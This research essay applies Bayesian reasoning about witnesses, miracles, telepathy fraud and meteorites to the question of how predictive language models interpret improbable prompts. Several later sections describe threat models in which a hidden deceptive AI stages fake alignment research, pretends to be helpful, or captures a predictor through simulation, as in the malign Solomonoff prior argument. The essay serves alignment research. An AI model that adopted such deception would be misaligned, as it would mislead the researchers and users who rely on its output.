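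Now suppose the user has chosen the weather so that rain on certain days keeps some voters at home in important districts, and politicians who favour very strict regulation of AI win an election. Each day's weather is as ordinary as before, but the predictor might now give more weight to the possibility that an AI has been engineering the weather, or at least the reports of it, because the AI in the staged world described earlier would have had a reason to do so.

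The size of the shift depends on how much the AI can work out about the user's choice. Suppose that one sequence in 1,000 would tip the election, which leaves about a million. If the AI knows only that the user wants one of these, it has to pick one at random, so *s* is one in a million and the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Only 10 of the weather's 30 bits of improbability are then evidence that the AI chose the weather, and these are the 10 that the user needed to get the right politicians elected. The other 20 are arbitrary and cancel, like the choice between "begin" and "start".

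If the AI can predict the exact sequence, as *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes, *s* is 1 and all 30 bits count. That assumption is more plausible for a user who calculates which sequence would give the largest majority than for one who takes the first suitable sequence from a random number generator, because a capable AI could do the same calculation and reach the same sequence.

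The same distinction applies to the earlier prompt about a world that restricts computer chips. The exact limit, whether 10,000 transistors or 11,000, matters little unless the AI can predict it. The existence of a limit matters more, because an AI that understood the user's purpose could expect one.

A useful detail may still be worth including even if it raises suspicion. Strict regulation makes it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI after the election, but it doesn't stop an AI that was already arranging the weather. Suppose regulation reduces the risk from a later AI from 20% to 5%. If the AI behind the weather had a prior of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises its probability to 9%, and the combined risk is about 14%, which is still below 20%. If its prior was 1 in 1,000, its probability rises to 50%, and the user would have been safer leaving the election out.

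### Choosing a condition at random

If an AI's influence depends on predicting the condition, the user could try to be unpredictable. Adam Jermyn, the second author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggested this in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. The user could think of ten strategies that would all work and pick one at random. Even an AI that knew the whole list could only guess which one, so *s* would be at most 0.1. Jermyn thought even 1,000 options might be possible, if that many weather patterns would push politics in a useful direction. The update could then easily favour the ordinary explanation, he noted.

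James Lucassen, who wrote the post, replied with an example in which a useful event has a probability of 1/4. If the user conditions on it and the AI can foresee this, the odds that the AI is in control rise by a factor of 4. Lucassen then supposes that there are four such events, only one of which can happen, and that the user picks one at random. The AI has to guess which, so *s* is also 1/4 and the odds do not change. But the user gains nothing either, because the four probabilities add up to 1 and one of the events would have happened anyway.

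The user gains something only if the events might not have happened. Lucassen gives each of the four events a probability of 1/8, which leaves a 50% chance that none of them occurs.

| Condition | *x* | *s* | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four events, which the user picks at random | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| "One of the four events happens" | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The odds double in both cases. Rolling dice before writing the prompt has the same effect as writing a vaguer prompt and letting the predictor fill in which event happened. Lucassen argues that choosing at random amounts to making a less specific request, so it raises less suspicion. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that a user should choose the least specific condition that achieves the goal.

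The events have to be mutually exclusive. If the four were independent, the AI could bring about all of them, so whichever one the user picked would have occurred. Then *s* would be 1, and picking at random would multiply the odds by 8. That would be worse than using the vaguer condition, which would multiply the odds by only 2.4 because the chance that at least one of the four events happens is about 41%.

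Lucassen wanted a more rigorous result before giving up on the idea, because it might still offer a gain with no downside in more complicated situations. Part of such a proof is short. Suppose that the events are mutually exclusive, that event *i* has probability *x*ᵢ, and that the user picks it with probability *q*ᵢ. Let *X* be the sum of the *x*ᵢ. An AI that knows these numbers can always bring about the event with the largest *q*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The average likelihood ratio over the user's choices then equals this largest *q*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, which is at least 1/*X* because the *q*ᵢ add up to 1 and the *x*ᵢ to *X*. The vaguer condition that one of the events happens also has a ratio of 1/*X*, so choosing at random can't do better on average.

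It can do worse when the probabilities are uneven. If they are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the vaguer condition again has a ratio of 2. But if the user picks each event a third of the time, an AI that always brings about one of the less probable events gets an average ratio of 2.7.

This argument uses the average likelihood ratio, which is a good guide to the average risk only while the AI's control remains improbable. It also assumes that the AI knows the user's list. Suppose instead that the AI suspects 20 exclusive events, including the four real ones, and chooses evenly among them. For an event with a probability of 1/8, *s* is now 1/20 and the ratio is 0.4, so the observation is evidence against the AI's control. The vaguer condition gives the same ratio, with *s* = 4/20 and *x* = 1/2, so the dice add no benefit. The user benefits from the AI's ignorance, as Price's gamblers did from the stranger's.

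## Does adding more evidence make an unlikely claim believable?

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, there was a long dispute over whether more evidence could ever make a miracle believable. David Hume, whom Price was answering with his lottery, had set the terms of the dispute in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume imagines hearing that a dead man has come back to life. He asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and he always rejects "the greater miracle". By this rule, testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

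George Campbell, one of Hume's early critics, called Hume's maxim a truism. If we replace "miraculous" with "improbable", he wrote, the maxim only tells us to believe whatever is more probable. It then agrees with Bayes' rule, provided that "its falsehood" means a false report of this particular event rather than any false report. Hume's more controversial claim was that no real testimony had met the maxim's condition. He held that no miracle in history had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense, education and integrity.

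### Why a bigger claim can be less convincing

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace warned in an 1814 essay, part of which Earman reprints, that people who tell of miracles "decrease rather than augment the belief which they wish to inspire". He reasoned that their stories make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying.

In one of his examples, someone draws a numbered ticket from an urn, and a witness who would gain a lot from announcing the highest number says that it came up. Suppose the witness lies one time in ten, and half of his lies name the highest number. The probability that he falsely reports the highest number (*s* in the earlier sections) is then about 5%, however many tickets there are. But the probability that the highest number really came up (*x*) falls as the number of tickets grows. With 1,000 tickets, the report has less than a 2% chance of being true, and with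 a million tickets, less than 0.002%.

Laplace used this reasoning against Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth pursuing. Someone who promises an infinity of happy lives is like a witness who says the highest number was drawn from an urn of endlessly many numbers. The promise's probability falls as fast as its value rises, so making it bigger adds nothing to its expected value.

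Similarly, changing "solution" to "solution with complete proofs" in the alignment headline makes a real breakthrough less probable, but a hoaxer only has to write three more words.

### How many witnesses would be enough?

Charles Babbage, best known for designing mechanical computers, accepted Hume's maxim and used it to argue against him in 1838. From past experience of death, he put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to 1. He then imagined six witnesses who don't know one another and are each right 99 times in 100. If their errors are unrelated, the odds against all six being wrong are about a trillion to 1, five times the odds against the man's return.

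In an appendix, Babbage assumes a trillion past deaths and less reliable witnesses, who tell one falsehood for every ten truths. Each witness multiplies the odds of the miracle by ten, so 13 are enough to make it more probable than not. He also considers a stricter reading of Hume, which requires the probability that the witnesses are all wrong to be smaller than the miracle's prior probability. Meeting that requirement takes 25 witnesses.

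Earman shows that the witnesses only have to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. They don't have to be right more often than wrong. Someone who reports a miracle 80% of the time when there was one, and 60% of the time when there wasn't, is nearly useless alone, but 97 such witnesses would overcome odds of a trillion to 1 against the miracle.

Agreement between witnesses is also stronger evidence when they had more ways to disagree. Laplace supposes that two witnesses, one truthful 90% of the time and the other 70%, name the same ticket drawn from an urn. If the urn holds only two tickets, the probability that they are right is 21/22. With 100 tickets, it rises to 2,079/2,080, because two liars would have to pick the same wrong number by chance.

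All these results depend on the witnesses being independent. Once we know whether the event happened, learning what one witness said must not change the probability of what another will say. Babbage and Laplace explicitly excluded collusion, but collusion is only one way for independence to fail. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the independence needed to challenge Hume's argument. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) goes through his argument and suggests that probably no real case meets the formal requirement. For example, two strangers at a magic show may never have spoken, but the same trick can fool them both.

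Earman accepts Babbage's theorem but does not believe in alien abductions, despite the large number of people who report them. Many of these people draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations. The similarity would be strong evidence if the reports were independent, but he thinks it comes from television and other media. He would take pieces of a flying saucer more seriously than these reports.

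Hume treated two large groups of witnesses differently. He would accept that the Earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600 if authors in all languages and travellers from everywhere agreed on it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had returned from the dead, even if her physicians, her court and Parliament all said so, because "knavery and folly" are so common. Whatever his reasons, the testimony about the queen could more easily be false, because a single plot could account for all of it, while a false story of worldwide darkness would need a great many plots.

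### When all the witnesses fail together

A small chance of shared failure is enough to undo Babbage's result. Suppose that each witness reports an event 90% of the time if it happened and 10% of the time if it didn't. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that something has compromised all of them, in which case they will all report the event regardless. If *n* witnesses agree that the event happened, their testimony multiplies the odds that it did by

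(0.99 × 0.9<sup>n</sup> + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1<sup>n</sup> + 0.01)

This likelihood ratio measures support for the event, whereas *s*/*x* in the earlier sections measured support for the hidden explanation.

| Unanimous witnesses | Ratio if they are independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 |
| 20 | About 10<sup>19</sup> | 13 |
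| 50 | About 10<sup>48</sup> | 1.5 |

The testimony is strongest with three witnesses, and each additional witness makes the event less credible. This is because an honest witness misses one event in ten, so 20 honest witnesses would all report a real event only 12% of the time, while compromised witnesses would always agree.

More accurate witnesses would eliminate the decline, but the ratio still could not exceed 100, because even if honest witnesses never made mistakes, the group would unanimously testify to a false event 1% of the time. Establishing Babbage's trillion-to-one miracle would require the probability of a shared failure to be below about one in a trillion.

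A dissenting witness can therefore be reassuring. If 19 witnesses report the event and one denies it, the ratio rises to about 10<sup>17</sup>, because compromised witnesses would never have disagreed. But a competent conspirator would arrange for some disagreement. If compromised witnesses disagreed exactly as often as honest witnesses to a real event, the ratio would be about 100 with or without the dissenter.

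In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to police identity parades. Based on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness has a 48% chance of failing to pick out the culprit and a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from everyone else in the line, and that 90% of witnesses in these parades pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

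The paper finds a similar idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital crimes, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. In the paper's model, excluding unanimous verdicts makes false convictions much less likely, though the paper acknowledges that judges who talk to each other are not independent.

Repeating a test on the same equipment has the same limit. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime with a randomized test that rejects a composite number at least 75% of the time. After 64 repetitions, the probability of accepting a composite should be at most 2<sup>−128</sup>. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> that, on a computer without error-correcting memory, a stray memory error within a month makes the program accept every number. Repeating the test doesn't reduce that probability,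 so the real risk is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the calculated one.

The limit is less strict when compromised measurements still contain some information about the truth. Confidence then falls for a while but rises again as data accumulate. A source that an adversary fully controls may contain no such information.

### Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses

In the telepathy case, a single source kept producing more data of the same kind. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, takes his figures from a 1954 book by Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer, and his former student Frederick Bateman. Gloria Stewart made 37,100 guesses at hidden cards, each with a one in five chance of being right. Chance alone would produce about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

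Over so many guesses, even a small excess, a hit rate of 25.4% instead of 20%, is overwhelming evidence against chance. The results are about 10<sup>136</sup> times as probable for someone with a steady 25.4% chance of being right as for someone who is guessing. Jaynes gave telepathy a prior of about one in ten billion, which this factor would easily overcome if chance were the only alternative.

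But his third explanation, deception, covers everything from honest recording errors to a hidden mirror or an invented experiment. Suppose these possibilities together have a prior of one in 1,000 and would make the reported scores as probable as telepathy would. The first few thousand guesses are enough to rule out chance, and they raise the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million. The other 30,000 or so guesses leave it there, and another million would too, because each result is as probable under deception as under telepathy.

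An experiment that makes deception harder could help. Jaynes concludes that believers in telepathy will persuade scientists only when they have made the total prior probability of deception lower than that of telepathy.

Later investigators found a great deal of evidence of deception by Soal rather than Mrs Stewart. *Samuel George Soal*, a Psi Encyclopedia article by the psychical researcher Donald West, describes how Betty Markwick re-examined Soal's experiments. In 1978, she reported that the target numbers for an earlier subject, Basil Shackleton, contained repeated sequences, sometimes with an extra digit inserted. The extra digits almost always matched Shackleton's guesses.

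Markwick and West studied the Stewart records and published their findings in 2018. Most of the score sheets were altered copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the surviving originals, some of the digits that produced hits differed from the others in ink or alignment. Markwick's account of how Soal changed the results during the sessions is a reconstruction, but West concludes that nobody can trust any of Soal's experiments with Mrs Stewart.

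Soal also altered details that did not affect the total score. His target sequence repeated the same digit less often than a random sequence should, so he overwrote some digits to add repeats. Bateman took the score sheets home to check, but on Markwick's account Soal had already altered the results, so the check was not independent of the fraud.

Markwick relied partly on dents that Soal's pen had left on the sheet below. Unlike further guesses, these dents were much more probable under deception than under telepathy.

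### Corroboration can favour a stronger rival

Evidence against one hidden explanation can leave another in its place. The earlier alignment headline is an example, with *x* = 0.00001 and the same hoax and AI-controlled source. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives the starting weights in the table below. Under these weights, the headline is almost certainly a hoax.

Other newspapers then confirm the story, well-known researchers discuss the result, and a university publishes the proofs. Suppose a real breakthrough would lead to all this one time in ten, a hoaxer could arrange it one time in 100,000, and an AI that controls all these sources would be certain to produce it.

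| Explanation | Weight before | Probability before | Multiply by | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00001 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 49.8% |
| Hoax | 0.001 | 98.9% | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 0.5% |
| AI-controlled source | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.000001 | 49.8% |

The corroboration raises the probability of the ordinary explanation, a real breakthrough, from 1% to almost 50%. It favors an AI-controlled source ten times as strongly. Before the corroboration, a hoax was so probable that the possibility of an AI-controlled source hardly mattered, but now that possibility is as likely as a real breakthrough. A second batch of evidence with the same three factors would raise the probability of an AI-controlled source to 91%.

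This result depends on the factor of 1 for the AI, which is the hardest number to justify. An AI that controls one newspaper may not control the university, and it may not choose to supply this particular corroboration. If it would do so only one time in ten, the ordinary explanation ends up with a probability of 90% and the AI with 9%. The effect of adding corroborating documents to a prompt therefore depends on how easily a capable deceiver could have supplied them, as well as on whether an ordinary hoaxer could.

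### Stones from the sky

People can reason in this way and still reject something true. In the late eighteenth century, most European scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. Isaac Newton had described the space between the planets as empty, and the folk traditions that included falling stones also included rains of blood, milk and wool.

Marvin (2007) reports in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* that more witnesses did little to change skeptics' minds about stones falling from the sky. In 1790, people near Barbotan in southern France said that stones had fallen after a fireball exploded. Jean Saint-Amans, who thought the story absurd, demanded an official testimonial. To his surprise, he soon received a notarized statement from a mayor that at least 300 citizens had seen the fall. He took it as further proof that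 country people were gullible.

The stones themselves were not convincing at first either. In 1769, the chemist Antoine-Laurent de Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed one that harvesters had reportedly seen fall at Lucé. They decided that lightning had struck a sandstone rich in pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur. A similar stone from another part of France did not change their view. They concluded only that lightning must strike such rocks more often than others.

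Ernst Chladni, a German physicist with a doctorate in law, published a list of 18 witnessed meteorite falls in 1794. The descriptions were so similar across countries and centuries that he thought the witnesses must be telling the truth. Babbage would later make a similar argument. Chladni's critics in effect denied that his witnesses were independent by regarding the reports as folk tales, which could resemble each other without being true.

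Two months later, stones fell near Siena, a city with a university and many foreign visitors. After that, Marvin writes, nobody in Italy disputed that stones fell, though scholars still argued over whether they came from volcanoes or formed in clouds. In 1802, the chemist Edward Howard published analyses of stones from several falls. They closely resembled each other but not known rocks from the Earth's crust. The metal in them contained nickel, as did mysterious masses of iron found on the ground.

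Howard's results were hard to reconcile with the sceptics' explanation. The editors of a French journal had suggested in 1796 that people who saw a fireball ran outside, found a blackish stone and assumed it had just fallen. That mistake could explain any number of sincere reports. But if people were picking up whatever was nearby, stones from different countries should not have shared such an unusual composition.

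The remaining doubters gave in after April 1803, when nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy. The French interior minister sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) describes how he first examined the local minerals and human artefacts, which could show whether such stones had been there already. He then took statements from travellers, coachmen, clergymen and others, a varied group unlikely to share a motive for lying.

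Historians give Biot different amounts of credit. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* holds him largely responsible for the change of opinion, because of the hundreds of interviews in his report. Marvin thinks Howard's chemistry had already persuaded some leading scientists.

Jaynes names Laplace among those who changed their minds after L'Aigle. In an essay written a decade later, Laplace still allows for extraordinary events. He would not believe a man who said he had thrown a hundred dice and all had landed on the same face. If he saw such a throw himself, he would first examine the circumstances and ask other eyewitnesses, to rule out hallucination and trickery. After that, he would accept it despite its extreme improbability.

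Jaynes himself faced similar disbelief. He and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the real figure made them suspect that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst eventually won people over by publishing many examples and giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose. A predictor that has only a prompt cannot make that check.

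## Which hidden explanations compete, and what would the predictor write under each?

A predictor given only a prompt has to divide its probability among all the possible explanations of how the text came about. The division matters to the user because each explanation leads to a different continuation. A weak parody would waste a few minutes of the user's time, but a user who built a new AI system from a manipulative AI's design could do enormous damage.

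Suppose the prompt continues from the alignment headline to the title page of the paper it reports on. The predictor now has to write the paper.

| Explanation | What makes it probable | What the predictor writes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or parody | Inventing a breakthrough costs an author nothing | A story or a joke | Uselessness |
| A prompt | People invent scenarios to get answers from predictors | A longer prompt | Uselessness |
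| Doctored records | Forgers want money or fame | A paper that would pass the checks a forger expects | Uselessness, or danger if someone relies on it |
| An AI author | AI systems do more and more research | Whatever that AI would write | Depends on the AI |
| A simulation that generates the predictor's data | One civilization could run a great many | Whatever suits the simulators | Danger |
| A hidden AI staging events | Some AIs might want to influence people who use predictors | A fake solution that serves the AI | Danger |

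The rows can overlap, since an AI could also write a parody or forge a newspaper.

### Fiction, parody and honest mistakes

Fiction is a strong rival explanation whenever a prompt describes something that people like to imagine but have not achieved, because a novelist can write that the alignment problem has been solved without knowing how to solve it. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a great title for a serious prompt, but also for an April Fools' post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write.

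The continuation would contain whatever suits the story or joke. A novelist might describe the celebrations and leave out the mathematics, while a parodist might define alignment so loosely that a toaster would count as aligned.

Small errors in a prompt are also evidence that it is fiction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might take a video for a scene from an animated film if it contains subtle violations of the laws of physics. A user who invents a newspaper report can make similar errors, such as naming a football correspondent as the author of a science story.

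Hubinger and colleagues regard fiction as a minor problem, because a user can add observations that would be unlikely if the paper were a joke. An honest mistake is harder to exclude. A reader of Adam Jermyn's post *Conditioning Generative Models* pointed out that a company might mistakenly announce that it had solved alignment, and everyone might believe it. The paper would then be sincere and detailed but wrong. This explanation is more dangerous than parody because people would see no sign of a joke and might act on the paper.

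One of Jermyn's own prompts has this problem. In it, Alice calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and is about to be interviewed. She could be an overconfident human who happened to score well on some test questions. To make this less likely, Jermyn adds 132 theorems with Alice's proofs, which an overconfident person would probably have got wrong.

### A prompt that looks like a prompt

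The true explanation for the headline is that the user made it up to get an answer out of a predictor, and a good enough predictor could work this out. Training data contains many prompts that people wrote for language models, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that for a sufficiently unlikely scenario, "this is a prompt" will become more probable than "this really happened".

If the predictor then writes what usually comes next in such a text, the user gets a continuation of the prompt, which might be another endorsement from a famous researcher or an instruction to explain the solution step by step. If the predictor infers that the text is an entry in a database of prompts, it might continue with an unrelated request for a poem about autumn.

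A predictor could recognize a prompt, understand that the scenario is invented, and still write what would follow if the scenario were true, just as a student can calculate when an imaginary train in an exam question arrives. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible but are unsure which behaviour training will produce. They don't consider the problem specific to safety, because a model that only lengthens its prompts is useless for almost everything, and developers will have to fix it anyway.

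They doubt that users can solve it by disguising their prompts, because some facts are much easier to check than to fake. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two prime numbers that a security company published as a challenge. Nobody had published the factors when they wrote in 2023. A computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. A user could easily write a news report from a future in which somebody has factored the number, but could not supply the factors.

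Leaving out the factors might also reveal that the user faked the announcement. If nine out of ten real announcements would include the factors and no fake one could, a fake announcement is ten times as likely as a real one to lack them. The alignment paper has the same weakness. A real newspaper report might quote the central theorem, but a user who could write that theorem would need the predictor less.

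A similar problem can arise once the predictor starts writing, because its output becomes part of the text it has to continue. If it is better at recognizing its own writing than at imitating other people's, it might conclude that it wrote the whole document. Any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the predictor would be predicting its own output. Hubinger and colleagues say that it is then very hard to guarantee anything about the output.

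### Doctored records

A forger, unlike a parodist, wants to be believed. A predictor that attributes the headline to a forger should therefore write a paper that would pass the checks the forger expects. An impressive abstract and some confident quotations may be enough if only journalists will read it, but fooling mathematicians takes a long argument with a flaw that is hard to find.

Some plans for using predictors rely on fake documents. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger imagine a user who wants research from a world where countries cooperate on alignment. The user writes fake press statements, news articles and research publications about this cooperation, then adds the title of a paper reviewing ten years of the resulting work. A predictor that concludes somebody forged these documents would be wrong only about the purpose of the forgery.

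A forged paper usually just wastes the reader's time. It becomes dangerous if a company uses the false solution to build a powerful AI, but an ordinary forger has no plan for that AI and only human skill at persuading people to build it. Hubinger and colleagues expect text by humans, even very unusual humans, to be fairly safe to read, but they do not extend this to text by AI systems.

### An AI author

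As AI systems improve, a larger share of excellent work comes from them. By 2022, machines had replaced exceptional people as the most likely source of a brilliant chess game, and the same shift has begun in mathematics.

Jermyn wanted Alice to be more capable than any human expert, so a later version of his prompt credits her with solving 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and adds that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. In 2022, nobody had a comparable record. Since then, AI has solved some famous open problems. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A predictor that knows about such results would probably take Alice for an AI, or for a person working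 with one. Jermyn's prompt never states that she is human, and its mention of "a human alignment researcher" interviewing her suggests that she isn't.

AI progress can make the prompt safer as well as more dangerous. Suppose it raises the probability of Alice's record in an honest world from one in a billion to one in a thousand, because an openly acknowledged AI can now account for the record. This reduces the likelihood ratio in favour of a hidden AI staging events by a factor of a million. A record that suggested a conspiracy in 2022 may soon have a plausible honest explanation.

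The predictor still has to infer what kind of AI Alice is. Jermyn considers a helpful Alice and a deceptive one, who wants to turn the world into paperclips and pretends to be helpful until she can. Either could solve 47 open problems and would have a reason to do so. That record is strong evidence against the overconfident human, but it doesn't change the odds between the helpful AI and the deceptive one.

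In an alignment paper, a helpful AI would try to solve the problem, although the predictor can't imitate abilities it doesn't have. A deceptive AI would write a paper that persuades people to build an AI that serves the deceptive AI's goals. Jermyn suggests asking Alice for some of her proofs and checking them. This would show that the theorems are true, but not why she proved them.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor imitating a malign superintelligence can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. They compare it to a human alignment researcher trying to act exactly as such an AI would. They write that nobody should trust this person's advice and that hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival. The predictor also doesn't need examples of malign superintelligence in its training data, since it only has to understand that one could exist.

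### A simulation that generates the data

The next explanation concerns the predictor's own situation. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a predictor might model its "camera", the process that turns the world into data. It could assume the camera is a fixed physical process, such as people writing text on the internet and a company collecting it. Or it could treat the camera as another unknown and consider any process that would have produced the same data, including a computer simulation run by somebody who can change it at will.

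Hubinger and colleagues call it anthropic capture when a predictor gives this possibility enough weight to affect its predictions. The simulators can then influence those predictions by deciding what happens next in their simulations. This could happen with any prompt if the predictor assigns simulations a high prior. It could also happen because a prompt is suspiciously convenient, for example if it reports a lucky result from a random number generator.

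David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) shows how this could work with a story about an Oracle, an AI that honestly answers questions about the future. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory from humanity. People ask the Oracle whether, if they go to war, their president will approve of that decision ten years later, and they ask the same about giving in. By any normal calculation they would win the war, and the demands are unjust, so the answer should be more favourable for war.

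But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations at such a moment would take little compute, and that there could be millions of simulated decisions for every real one of this importance. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. One reason to run such a simulation would be to influence real Oracles that reason in the same way. The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than human ones, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would therefore show it an approving president if humanity gives in and a disapproving one if humanity goes to war. The Oracle predicts these reactions, and humanity surrenders the territory.

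Given the alignment headline, a captured predictor would write a normal-looking paper up to the point where its contents affect what readers do. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then provides it. The paper's "solution" might recommend building such an AI.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake in the story is asking for a probability. The decision matters far more if the universe is real than if it is a short simulation, so people should weigh the outcomes by their importance. He suspects that he is in a simulation while writing about simulations, but says he would bet almost as if he were not. A pure predictor does not weigh outcomes by importance, because its task is to predict what it will observe.

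Rewording the prompt helps little because anything a user can describe could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical idea of its camera, and they think being confident that a model has one will probably require tools for inspecting its internals. A model might never represent the simulation hypothesis, because doing so doesn't improve its performance in training. But if it learns a very general method of searching for explanations, simulations will be among the explanations it finds.

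A milder version of the problem can occur even when the predictor accepts the scenario. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes decisions by having a language model predict interviews with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious to the predicted Gates that somebody is using his answers to run a company, and he might conclude that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues do not know how he would react.

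### Why a hidden AI would stage events

A hidden AI could stage events in front of the camera without tampering with it, whereas a simulator fakes the camera itself. So even a predictor with a fixed idea of its camera might infer that the events were staged. But it is unclear why an AI that already controls its world would spend years producing fake alignment research.

Lucassen and Hubinger answer that the AI wants influence in other worlds, including ones where it does not exist. It expects people there to build predictors and ask them for outstanding alignment research, so it makes its own world appear to produce such research and writes the results itself. When someone in another world prompts a predictor with a similar scenario, the AI's world is one of those that fit the prompt. If the predictor samples that world, the paper it outputs contains the AI's design, and anyone who follows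 the design builds an AI with the same goals.

The staged world may exist only in the predictor's probabilities. All of the influence comes from the predictor working out what such an AI would write, so nothing has to travel between the worlds.

One motive Lucassen and Hubinger mention is that the AI may suspect its own world is a prediction or a simulation, however real it looks, in which case the people reading the output are the ones who matter. Another is that it may practise what they call evidential cooperation in large worlds, where an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It therefore helps further their goals, expecting them to further its own.

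The third motive comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A being that predicts people very accurately tosses a coin, which lands tails, and asks someone for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid them $10,000, but only if it had predicted that they would hand over the $100 after tails. Paying now brings no benefit, but people disposed to pay do better on average over both outcomes. An AI that reasons this way would accept a worse outcome in the world it controls for the sake of a world that might have existed instead.

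An AI may give up little by faking alignment research. In an imagined monologue that Lucassen and Hubinger call highly anthropomorphized, the AI has whole galaxies at its disposal and decides that a thousand years of fake research would use a trivial share of its resources.

Many AIs would not care about other worlds. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, but think the danger exists as long as some would care and the predictor knows it. The proportion still affects *s*. If one hostile AI in a hundred would stage events, and the rest would almost never produce the headline, then *s* is at most about 0.01, even if those that stage events always succeed.

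### Did an AI arrange it, or did people do something odd?

Participants in the discussion under Jermyn's post disagreed about a world in which people have outlawed simulations. One guessed that it would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, but that its researchers could still solve alignment. The participant who feared a staged world gave the reason that "the solomonoff prior is malign".

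The Solomonoff prior is a theoretical way of assigning probabilities to everything that could have produced some data. Every computer program that would output the data gets a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, but running time doesn't affect it. A very short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent life evolves.

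Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that life in a simple universe could manipulate the Solomonoff prior, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller account. If beings in such a universe simulate ours, the shortest program for predicting our observations might run their universe and read the answer from their simulation. They could then alter the simulation to influence anyone who makes decisions using the prior.

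Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a version of the calculation by Wei Dai, a participant in the debate. It concerns a planet called Predictoria and a civilization called Adversaria that simulates it. If both obey the same laws of physics, the programs for predicting what Predictoria observes have approximately these lengths:

real planet = laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + location of the planet

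simulated planet = laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + location of the simulation

The simulation technology adds nothing to the second length because it develops from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the two lengths are equal and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together outweigh the real planet by a trillion to one. But if each simulation took just 40 more bits to describe than the real planet, its weight would be about a trillion times smaller and the advantage would disappear.

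Wyeth had been sceptical because he thought a predictor with good reasons to suspect a simulation would be right to do so. He changed his mind partly because the Solomonoff prior does not assume that a predictor is a physical thing in the world. It allows observations to come from inside a star or a random dust cloud as well as from a robot's sensors, so it needs extra bits to specify a robot. Adversaria avoids most of these extra bits because it is interested only in places where someone makes decisions.

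He still lists many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. It may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against it. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so the argument needs another step to apply to a real predictor. The commenter on Jermyn's post argued that this step fails because a language model learns its prior from text, and nothing makes that prior favor short descriptions. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) similarly argues that a language model asked for a world with a lot of paperclips would describe someone buying them from a shop, not an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

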